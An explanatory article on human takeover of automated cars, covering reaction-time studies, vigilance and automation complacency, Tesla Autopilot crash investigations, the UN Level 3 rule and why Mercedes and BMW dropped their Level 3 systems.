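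With a five-second warning, people first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds. With a seven-second warning, the averages were 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. People used part of the extra time to decide what to do and part to carry out the manoeuvre.

They drove much more roughly than the comparison group. Peak acceleration, which shows how hard someone brakes or swerves, averaged 6.8 m/s² with the five-second warning and 5.7 m/s² with the seven-second one. The people driving by hand averaged 2.9 and 1.8 m/s². Two people with the shorter warning swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of those who moved into the middle lane looked over their shoulder first. The lane was empty, but with a car in the blind spot, some of these takeovers could have ended in a collision.

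Gold and colleagues conclude that people with less warning react faster but worse. Their acceleration figures support this only weakly, because the difference between five and seven seconds of warning was not statistically significant. The difference between automated and manual driving was significant for both warning times, though only 13 people in the comparison group provided usable data. That difference supports Krafcik's argument about lost awareness and suggests that the loss affects even people who respond promptly.

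A driver can also take over quickly and still fail. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) describes a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. In a paper on takeover requests, Schwarz cites data suggesting that drivers may need about 15 seconds to regain control after highly automated driving and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilise the car.

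### Why some people take 20 seconds

The BMW employees had a crash in front of them, but many requests on real roads would be less urgent, such as when the car approaches its motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested non-emergency takeovers in a simulator with 26 drivers, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system. They drove at 70 mph, and takeover requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

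Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and people who had been reading were slower and varied more. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton says designers must accommodate this full range, not just the mean or median. Eriksson warns against using a warning time from research on emergencies, such as seven seconds, because drivers might swerve or brake harshly to meet the deadline when nothing on the road requires it.

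An experiment with a real car shows how much the wording of the request matters. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) ran it for NHTSA with help from General Motors and Google, and reported it in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*. They put 25 people in a prototype on a test track for 90 minutes, gave them a tablet to use as they liked, and issued one takeover request in each half-hour session.

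When people heard an urgent alarm to turn the system off immediately, they regained control after an average of 2.3 seconds, and after 2.1 seconds when there was a box in the road ahead. When the car instead began with a countdown timer and a message to prepare for manual control, they took an average of 17.0 seconds. The countdown was the first of four increasingly urgent stages, and everyone took over before the third. Most of this delay was probably deliberate, since the countdown showed people how much time they had.

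In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) also distinguish between a driver's ability to take over quickly and their motivation to do so. A driver who responds slowly in an experiment may be finishing a paragraph, or may be unable to make sense of the road. Blanco and colleagues saw some people prioritize their other task over driving, and thought they might have felt obliged to finish it first.

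### The average and the slow tail

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Individual times varied more widely. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, where participants' times had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 9.3 seconds, so some participants probably took around half a minute.

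The mean of about 2.72 seconds is an average over hundreds of conditions, and many people in those studies needed longer. It also leaves out participants who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Yet *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes it as generally considered the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely.

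A warning has to be long enough for nearly every driver, so the slowest responses matter more than the mean. Zhang and colleagues note that crashes may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe warning time. But they found that groups with slower average responses also tended to vary more, so a change that slows the typical driver is likely to slow the slowest drivers even more.

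### How far a car travels in ten seconds

Regulators also use a figure of ten seconds in their rules for Level 3 cars. During a ten-second warning, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The table gives the distances travelled at both speeds during the measured takeover times, assuming that the car does not slow down.

| Time until the driver acts | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
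|---|---|---|
| 1.9 s (fastest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 32 m | 69 m |
| 2.72 s (mean in Zhang and colleagues) | 45 m | 98 m |
| 10 s (the whole warning) | 167 m | 361 m |
| 17.0 s (mean with a countdown in Blanco and colleagues) | 283 m | 614 m |
| 25.7 s (slowest in Eriksson and Stanton) | 428 m | 928 m |

At 130 km/h, a driver with the mean takeover time would take control 263 metres before the hazard, and the slowest driver would do so more than 500 metres past it. But the slowest driver was under no time pressure and might well have taken over faster in an emergency, so the table doesn't predict who would crash.

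Drivers also need time to brake, so a ten-second warning leaves them less time to react at motorway speed. If the driver brakes at a steady 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, the car needs 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 163 metres from 130 km/h. To stop before the hazard, the driver has to start braking within 7.9 seconds of the warning at the lower speed and 5.5 seconds at the higher one. In general, this deadline is the warning time minus *v*/2*a*, where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking rate.

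The spread of takeover times can be used to estimate how many people might miss these deadlines. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually cluster at the fast end with a long tail of slower ones, as in a log-normal distribution. If these drivers' times followed that distribution, about 1% would need more than the full ten seconds, about 5% would brake too late at 60 km/h, and about 22% would brake too late at 130 km/h. This is only a rough illustration, because the situation in the experiment was not urgent and real drivers could brake harder or steer around the hazard.

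Small experiments often miss the slowest drivers. If about 1% of people take longer than ten seconds, an experiment in which 26 people each take over once will probably include none of them. If every takeover in an experiment succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of takeovers, at the 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one takeover in 1,000 fails, researchers would need about 3,000 successes in a row under realistic conditions. That is about two-thirds of the number of people in all 129 studies combined.

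A longer warning would help some of the slow drivers, but the car has to detect the problem in time. It can find its motorway exit on a map many kilometres ahead, but it may not detect a crash around a bend until the last few seconds. Drivers may also mistake very early warnings for false alarms. Liang and colleagues list experiments with recommended warning times of between 5 and 15 seconds. They suggest that cars should instead predict how long the driver will need and add a safety margin, but say this needs further testing.

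### Phones, traffic and naps

In the studies Zhang and colleagues combined, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. They recommend that drivers not be allowed to use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

Heavy traffic seems to slow drivers' takeovers more than talking on the phone does. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), which Liang and colleagues include in their review, younger drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the time only to 2.76 seconds. This fits the idea that people need time to understand the scene, since a crowded road gives them more to understand.

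A fallback-ready user is not supposed to sleep, but some may nod off, as one of Google's testers did. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an alarm wakes such a driver. They asked 24 people to sleep no more than four hours the night before and then to nap in a simulator during automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. The takeover request raised the reclined seat and sounded a tone, and participants had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel.

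Takeover times rose most clearly after the lightest stage of sleep. After deeper sleep, the increase was not statistically significant, but drivers made more errors once they were driving. A carmaker that measured only how quickly people pressed the button could miss these errors, which are the more dangerous problem. Drivers woken from deeper sleep also had higher heart rates, even though their brain activity still showed signs of sleep. Tomzig and colleagues attribute the higher heart rates to stress and advise against waking drivers from deeper sleep. If it happens anyway, the driver should have time to recover before taking control.

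Airlines face the same problem. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and seven passengers were injured in the incident that followed.

### Practice and better alarms

In the studies Zhang and colleagues analysed, drivers took over about a second sooner the second time than the first. Being able to anticipate the request saved about half a second. These gains suggest that carmakers could usefully train buyers. But the second attempt usually came soon after the first, so it is less clear how much of the benefit would remain for someone who is asked to take over once every few months.

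Alarms that people can hear or feel also work better than a light. In a Level 2 experiment, Blanco and colleagues found that people took 4.8 seconds to regain control after a purely visual alert and 1.3 seconds when the seat vibrated as well. Some people missed the less urgent light. Sound or vibration also led people to take over about 1.4 seconds sooner in the few studies that Zhang and colleagues could compare. They expect little further gain from new kinds of alarm and would rather see effort go into preparing drivers.

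According to Nair, buzzers and vibrating seats were not enough for Ford's engineers. A vibrating seat helps the driver notice the request, but the driver still has to understand what is happening on the road. An alarm that indicates where the hazard is might help with that. Such alarms have not reduced average takeover times, but they could improve how well drivers take over.

Frequent alarms can also lose some of their effect. In another Level 2 experiment, Blanco and colleagues prompted people to look back at the road whenever they had looked away for too long. The average response time rose from 2.4 seconds in the first hour to 3.0 seconds in the second and third. The researchers suggest that people may have responded more slowly because the prompts did not signal a fault they had to correct.

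### Differences between experiments and real roads

Of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, only five used a real car. People in a simulator might react more slowly because they know they can't be hurt, or faster because they know the experiment is about takeovers. *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (2025) varied the length of its trials so that participants couldn't predict when they would be asked to take over, but each trial lasted only three to five minutes. In *Highly automated driving* (2025), participants practised switching the automation on and off before the test. A commuter might go weeks without a request and forget what the alarm means.

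The available figures from real cars look better. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases reported by four vehicle manufacturers. But the people in these cases were probably test drivers, whose job was to watch the car. If so, their times are a poor guide to how a commuter reading a book would respond.

Nearly all of these experiments also assume that the car will detect its limits in time to warn the driver. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* put two real cars in situations that made them leave their lanes. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before crossing the line and the other 0.47 seconds before. These were probably Level 2 systems, which aren't required to warn the driver. But even the fastest group in the 129 studies took 0.69 seconds on average, so a driver who waited for either car's alarm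 would almost certainly have been too late.

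## Why do people miss failures that nobody warns them about?

People miss these failures mainly because the system usually works. During long stretches without trouble, their attention fades, they come to trust the system and they get out of practice. Researchers measure takeover times from an alarm, so those times don't capture this effect. A more reliable system fails less often, but it isn't always safer, because the person supervising it may catch a smaller share of its failures.

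### Watching for something that rarely happens

Research on vigilance began in the Second World War with British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, accuracy stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15.

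Someone supervising a good system may miss failures more because they are rare than because the person has been watching for a long time. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and they respond more slowly to the ones they detect. People who start with frequent signals also do better later than people who start with rare ones, even when both groups face the same task. By that reasoning, a driver whose first car drifted out of its lane every few minutes would supervise better than a driver whose car has never gone wrong.

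Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell a signal from the background and how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. In many vigilance experiments, the decline comes only from a change in the second. People become more reluctant to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are.

Mackworth's results don't show how long a commuter can stay alert, because a motorway offers more to look at than a blank dial. Some experiments with complex displays found little or no decline in detection over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

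### Looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car

Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Someone with several things to do attends to whatever seems to need attention, and a machine that has been right all morning doesn't seem to need it. People respond especially badly the first time such a machine fails.

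Knowing about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Raffi Krikorian certainly understood the risk, because he used to run Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to intervene. In an account that dshr quotes, Krikorian says he had come to use his own Tesla's Full Self-Driving system habitually over three years before the car hit a wall. He felt the steering wheel jerk and tried to take over, but the car crashed within seconds. His memory of the crash is hazy, and one case proves little.

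*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attention and training are enough for drivers to catch such failures. In the experiment, 76 Volvo Cars employees each supervised a car that followed another one round a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. The test car drove almost flawlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved aside about three seconds before an obstacle, either a full rubbish bag or a balloon shaped like a car. The test car neither braked nor warned the driver, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle.

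All of these drivers received reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixty had also attended a half-hour class, usually days earlier, which explained that the car would not detect objects in the road. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

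Most of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car or realised too late that it would not act. One almost started to steer but thought the car would go round the bag. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the videos in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that the drivers who crashed were later at every step, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking. Some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. They gave those ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining the crash to themselves, but the delays on video fit what they said. A driver who waits two seconds to see whether the car will react has used up most of the three seconds available.

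Many of the people who crashed had their eyes on the obstacle, as Victor and colleagues stress, but looking away still mattered. Among the 60 drivers who took the class, 38% of those who crashed glanced away during the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. The setting may also have made people passive, since researchers sat in the car and the track was otherwise empty. Nobody drove the route by hand, so the experiment can't show how many people would have hit the obstacle without automation.

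A 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, does include manual driving. People responded to hazards later, and closer to a collision, when supervising a hands-off system than when driving themselves. There was no consistent difference in when they first looked at a pedestrian approaching from the left, so the delay in that case seems to have come between seeing the pedestrian and deciding to act, as it did for many of the Volvo drivers.

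### Doctors without their AI

Skills also fade when people stop using them, though the best recent evidence comes from medicine, not driving. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. The software gives no alarm for a growth it misses, so the doctor still has to search. The adenoma detection rate, the usual measure of how well doctors search, is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

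In a study published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. It also notes that the doctors may have seen different kinds of patients in the two periods, or that the rate may have been changing anyway.

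A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Given the statistical uncertainty, there could have been a modest decline, but probably not one as large as the Polish estimate.

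The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss could be temporary. If so, "skill decay" may be the wrong name for what happened in Poland. An experienced doctor is unlikely to forget how to find a growth in three months, but could get used to the software pointing it out. In another experiment, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they used such software.

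AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better on their own than conventionally trained doctors, but the study included only six doctors.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, had already connected attention, trust and skill in a single argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Her argument begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not automate and check that everything else is working.

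In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge cited Mackworth to argue that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but someone must still notice if the alarm fails. An operator who has seen the plant run well for a long time won't be checking. Managers can require operators to keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

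The operator must also be able to take over. That requires manual skill, which fades without practice, and an understanding of what the plant is doing, which takes time to develop. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the plant was doing. When an automated plant needs a human, something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal despite having had less practice.

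Bainbridge then pointed out that the company had bought the computer because it made better decisions than the operator. The operator cannot follow those decisions as fast as the computer makes them, so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called monitoring the computer "an impossible task". The most successful systems may need the most operator training, because they give people the least practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. Car drivers may be at a similar stage, since most of today's drivers learned in cars that could not steer themselves.

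"Impossible" is too strong for some of this. Accuracy in Mackworth's test fell by about a tenth, so people still caught many signals. A driver also doesn't need to follow a computer's calculations to see a lorry across the road. The argument explains why a human backup gets worse as automation improves, but not how much worse. Still, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that depend on technology and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained.

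Bainbridge also suggested remedies. The system should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a control system can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until it is too late to correct.

### Tesla drivers who braked late or not at all

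NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, provides examples of unannounced failures on real roads. The agency opened the investigation after Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes. By June 2022, it had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs (Fortune, 2022).

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these frontal crashes. It would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for more than ten. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which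 investigators had records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake at all or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, for instance, a Model Y in Virginia hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid it.

The drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks with a system that did a lot and was easy to switch on. If a driver turned the wheel, Autopilot stopped steering, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. NHTSA thought Autopilot's response could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

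It could also leave drivers unsure who was steering. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. NHTSA studied 55 of these in detail, and in 43 the car crashed within five seconds. The system had not malfunctioned, but the driver may not have known that they now had to steer.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings. The following April, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the first investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

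NHTSA's 82% covers only drivers who crashed, not all Autopilot users. A driver who saw the lorry and braked in time had no crash to report, so NHTSA's figures cannot show how often drivers miss a failure.

### When a better system leaves more failures unhandled

A simple model shows why that missing number matters:

*unhandled failures = failure rate × share missed*

The failure rate is how often the system gets something wrong over a given distance, and the share missed is the proportion of those failures that the person doesn't correct in time. Improving the system reduces the number of missed failures only if the failure rate falls by a larger factor than the share missed rises. All the numbers in this table are invented.

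| Invented case | Failures | Share missed | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Improved system, inattentive drivers | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Improved system, very inattentive drivers | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Improved system, fairly attentive drivers | 10 | 20% | 2 |

The improved system fails a tenth as often in all three cases, so it is safer only if the share of failures that drivers miss rises less than tenfold. If drivers miss 60% of failures, that share is 12 times what it was before, and unhandled failures rise from 5 to 6. At 80%, the share is 16 times as high, and unhandled failures rise from 5 to 8. At 20%, it is only 4 times as high, and unhandled failures fall from 5 to 2. The two systems are equally safe when drivers of the improved one miss half of its failures.

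This problem has a limit, because drivers can't miss more failures than occur. If the improved system failed only four times over the same distance, it would lead to fewer missed failures than the original even if every driver were asleep. The danger comes from systems that are good enough for people to stop watching but still need someone to watch. The same calculation applies to other kinds of supervision, such as approving the actions of an AI agent that carries out tasks by running code or using websites.

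The model assumes that all failures are equally serious and equally easy to notice, but engineers may fix the common, obvious ones first and leave the ones that are hardest for people to spot. The model also leaves out the mistakes that the system prevents. A car that brakes for hazards its driver has not seen may prevent more harm than its unhandled failures cause, so a full comparison would count all crashes with and without the system.

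### Which case is typical?

None of these studies measured both the failure rate and the missed share as a system improved, so we don't yet know which row of the table is typical. The vigilance experiments support the assumption that people miss a larger share of rarer signals, but they don't show how steeply that share rises on a real road as failures become rarer. The assumption also fits a meta-analysis, cited by Victor and colleagues, of 18 studies mostly of industrial control and aviation. It found that with more automation, people did better at routine work but were less aware of the situation and had more trouble recovering from failures.

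The Volvo experiment gives a rough estimate of the share of failures that drivers miss, 28% after half an hour with a nearly perfect system. If drivers of a cruder car missed 5% of its failures, as in the invented example, the better car would have fewer missed failures as long as it failed less than about a fifth as often. A large improvement in the technology could achieve that. But half an hour on a test track may not predict how drivers respond after a year without a failure.

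Crash rates would give a more direct answer, but NHTSA considers Autopilot's true rate uncertain. Tesla mostly learns of crashes through the car's data link when an airbag or similar device goes off, but airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Many carmakers with similar systems rely on customers to report crashes, so comparing carmakers by their number of reports would be misleading.

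Colonoscopy has better data on the overall result, and some of it is encouraging. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of examinations with AI and 46.6% without it. Doctors found more with the software, even if relying on it made them overlook some adenomas. In the Norwegian trial, only the less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. That trial ignored growths smaller than 5 mm, which may account for some of the difference between the two results.

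If the Danish gain of 12.5 points and the Polish loss of 6 points both applied at one hospital, it would find more adenomas overall once it used AI in about a third of its examinations. This is only a rough calculation from two different groups of patients, but it shows that overall results can improve even as people get worse at working alone. A better system could still do more harm, but the evidence does not show that this usually happens.

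Monitoring the person can also reduce the share of failures that people miss. In the Volvo study, an earlier group of 30 drivers received no reminders, and 11 of them looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The researchers then added reminders and fuller instructions, and none of the 16 drivers in the next group looked away for that long. The study can't show how many crashes this prevented, because the car braked by itself for the earlier group. But Pipkorn and colleagues note that most of the drivers who crashed had been watching the road less during the preceding half-hour. A monitoring system might therefore identify some of the people at risk before anything goes wrong. It would have to judge attention better than Ford's did before the BlueCruise crashes, and it would still miss a driver who watches the road and expects the car to brake.

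Another approach is to swap the roles, so that the person drives and the automation is the backup. In a simulator study with 91 people at Delft University of Technology, de Winter and his co-workers tested cars in which the automation takes control only if an eye-tracking camera finds the driver distracted. The car does not signal when the backup is active, in the hope that drivers won't come to rely on it.

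## What happened to the carmakers that sold Level 3?

Mercedes-Benz and BMW, the only carmakers selling Level 3 cars in Germany, both dropped the feature from their flagship models in early 2026. They said customers got too little from it, and neither blamed drivers who had failed to take over. This doesn't prove Google and Ford wrong about the handoff, because both systems relied on the driver much less than the car Google and Ford had in mind. They worked mainly in slow motorway traffic and had to stop the car if the driver didn't respond.

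### What the UN rule requires

SAE's levels are only definitions. To sell a Level 3 car in Europe, a carmaker needs approval under a separate rule, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that drive on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The rule took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. It originally capped speed at 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

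The car has to check throughout the drive that someone is available to take over. If the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car issues a takeover request. It must also detect at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it can't, it gives a warning, and after at most 15 seconds without a reaction it issues a takeover request. This check is looser than the one that annoyed Ford's test drivers, because drivers can look away from the road as long as they are awake and in their seats.

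Under these limits, a driver could be asleep for 45 seconds before the takeover request comes. A car at 130 km/h covers about 1.6 km in that time. The system is still driving, so the delay matters only if something else goes wrong meanwhile.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as its motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the exit if nobody responds. When something unexpected happens, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The car then keeps driving, makes the warning more insistent within four seconds, and shuts off any film or e-mail on its built-in screens. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins to stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure. The hazard itself may be less than ten seconds away.

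During the stop, the car turns on its hazard lamps and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. It can't drive off again until the driver acts.

The rule also covers people who grab the wheel before they have understood the traffic. When a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver's eyes or head are directed at the driving task before it gives up control, unless the driver is also braking. This check can't establish what the driver has understood, since many of the Volvo employees who hit the obstacle on the test track were looking straight at it.

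### Does the automatic stop answer the objection?

Defenders of Level 3 argue that a long warning followed by a safe stop removes the danger of an inattentive driver. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes such a system, in which the car alerts drivers with lights and sounds and comes to a controlled standstill if they don't respond.

The stop does deal with drivers who respond very slowly. If a car travelling at 60 km/h starts braking at 4 m/s² ten seconds after the request, it stops about 14 seconds and 200 metres after the request. From 130 km/h, it needs about 19 seconds and 525 metres. In either case, the car would have stopped before the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took over.

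The rule also makes the system responsible for many sudden hazards. A car approved under Regulation 157 must be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, like the one in the BMW simulator experiment. It must also brake as hard as necessary when a collision is imminent, even while waiting for the driver to respond to a takeover request.

This answers part of the objection well, but it relies on a Level 4 capability, since the car stops itself without a person's help after the ten-second wait. The more dependably it can do this, the less it needs a fallback-ready user.

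The driver may still have to take over after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a fault in the brakes. Under the rule, a system that can then no longer meet its requirements should aim for a safe handoff. Such failures should be very rare, but a driver who has never practised for one would have to take over a malfunctioning car, which is the situation Bainbridge described in automated plants.

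The automatic stop also doesn't help when a driver takes over promptly but drives badly, because the countdown ends once the driver has control. Emergency braking stays available, but the driver has to choose the right lane and check the blind spot. The automatic stop wouldn't have prevented the harsh braking and swerving that Gold and colleagues measured.

A Level 3 car that stops because its driver has fallen asleep could be hit from behind, like the stationary cars in the BlueCruise crashes. The risk is smaller in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are also moving slowly. It grows with speed, which is a good reason for the rule to require automatic lane changes above 60 km/h.

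### The cars and their customers

The main Level 3 systems for private cars outside China had similar limits.

| System | Availability | Top speed | Where it worked | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A8 | Announced in 2017, never activated | 60 km/h | Nowhere | None |
| Honda Legend | 2021 | 50 km/h | Japanese motorways | Lease only |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany | 2022 | 60 km/h, then 95 km/h | German motorways | About €6,000–7,000 |
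| Mercedes Drive Pilot, US | Late 2023 | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Parts of California and Nevada | $2,500 a year |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | March 2024 | 60 km/h | German motorways | €6,000 |

Audi announced a traffic-jam system for the A8 more than three years before Regulation 157 took effect. Audi never switched the system on for customers, so the A8 provides no evidence about how buyers handle takeover requests. According to ArcaMax, Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot was the first Level 3 technology certified in Japan. Honda offered only 100 Legends with the system, all for lease, so the car was closer to a public trial than a mass-market product.

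In June 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Mercedes the first permit to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public (California DMV, 2023). But the system, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather, and where the lane markings were readable (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

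The only available sales figure is from California. Using state records, Fortune (2024) found that 65 Drive Pilot cars were on offer there by 11 April 2024 and that one had sold. The figure covers one state a few months after the launch, so it can't be used to estimate sales in Germany or over the system's whole life.

BMW's system had the technical advantage of also working in the dark. It let the driver write e-mails or watch videos in slow motorway traffic, but only in Germany. BMW already sold a cheaper Level 2 system that worked at up to 130 km/h and let drivers take their hands off the wheel if they kept watching the road.

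### Why Mercedes and BMW gave up

In January 2026, Mercedes confirmed that its updated S-Class would not have Drive Pilot. Mercedes spokesman Tobias Mueller said the company didn't want to offer a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers, and that a better one would follow in two or three years. BMW made a similar decision in February for the updated 7 Series. It cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

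S&P Global, a market analysis company, also points to high costs. The cars needed lidar, radar, cameras and powerful computers for a feature that drivers could seldom use and often switched itself off. In March 2026, BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis, the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, citing cost, the difficulty of validating the system and limited consumer interest.

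Buyers had good reason to hesitate. When the traffic jam clears and the cars around her pass 60 km/h, the commuter has to put her book down and drive, whereas on a train she could keep reading. If Drive Pilot gave her ten usable minutes on each of 230 working days, the American subscription would cost about $65 per hour of free time.

Mark Fields of Ford had expected the same reluctance towards a car that kept prompting its driver. The German cars let the driver look away, but only for short periods, so the benefit was still small.

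The handoff may have contributed to this indirectly. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, which gives it a reason to restrict the system to easy conditions. Low speeds and simple roads also make a late or clumsy takeover less dangerous. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), an analyst's summary, disputes the purely commercial explanation and describes the handover problem as "managed rather than solved". That view is plausible, but the restrictions had other causes too. The original UN speed cap applied to all carmakers, and only a few countries, including Germany, have adopted the 130 km/h limit into national law.

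S&P Global concludes that the early systems "work technically", but gives no crash or takeover data to support this. The withdrawals show that a carmaker can restrict Level 3 so heavily that few people want to pay for it. They don't show whether the carmaker could have relaxed the restrictions safely.

Mercedes and BMW are now concentrating on motorway cars that need supervision, the kind Google gave up on. BMW's new motorway assistant is a Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* puts the expected price at about €1,450 in the 7 Series, less than a quarter of the price of the Level 3 option. Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes also plans to allow hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h soon, with the driver still paying attention.

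With this change, the driver has to supervise continuously at high speed instead of waiting for an alarm at low speed, and is responsible again. The change makes commercial sense, but the research on vigilance gives no reason to think it makes the driver a more reliable backup.

### What a clean record would prove

Neither Mercedes nor BMW cited a crash or a missed takeover request among its reasons. Even if their systems never caused harm, that would be only weak evidence of safety, because few cars used them, and only in a narrow range of conditions.

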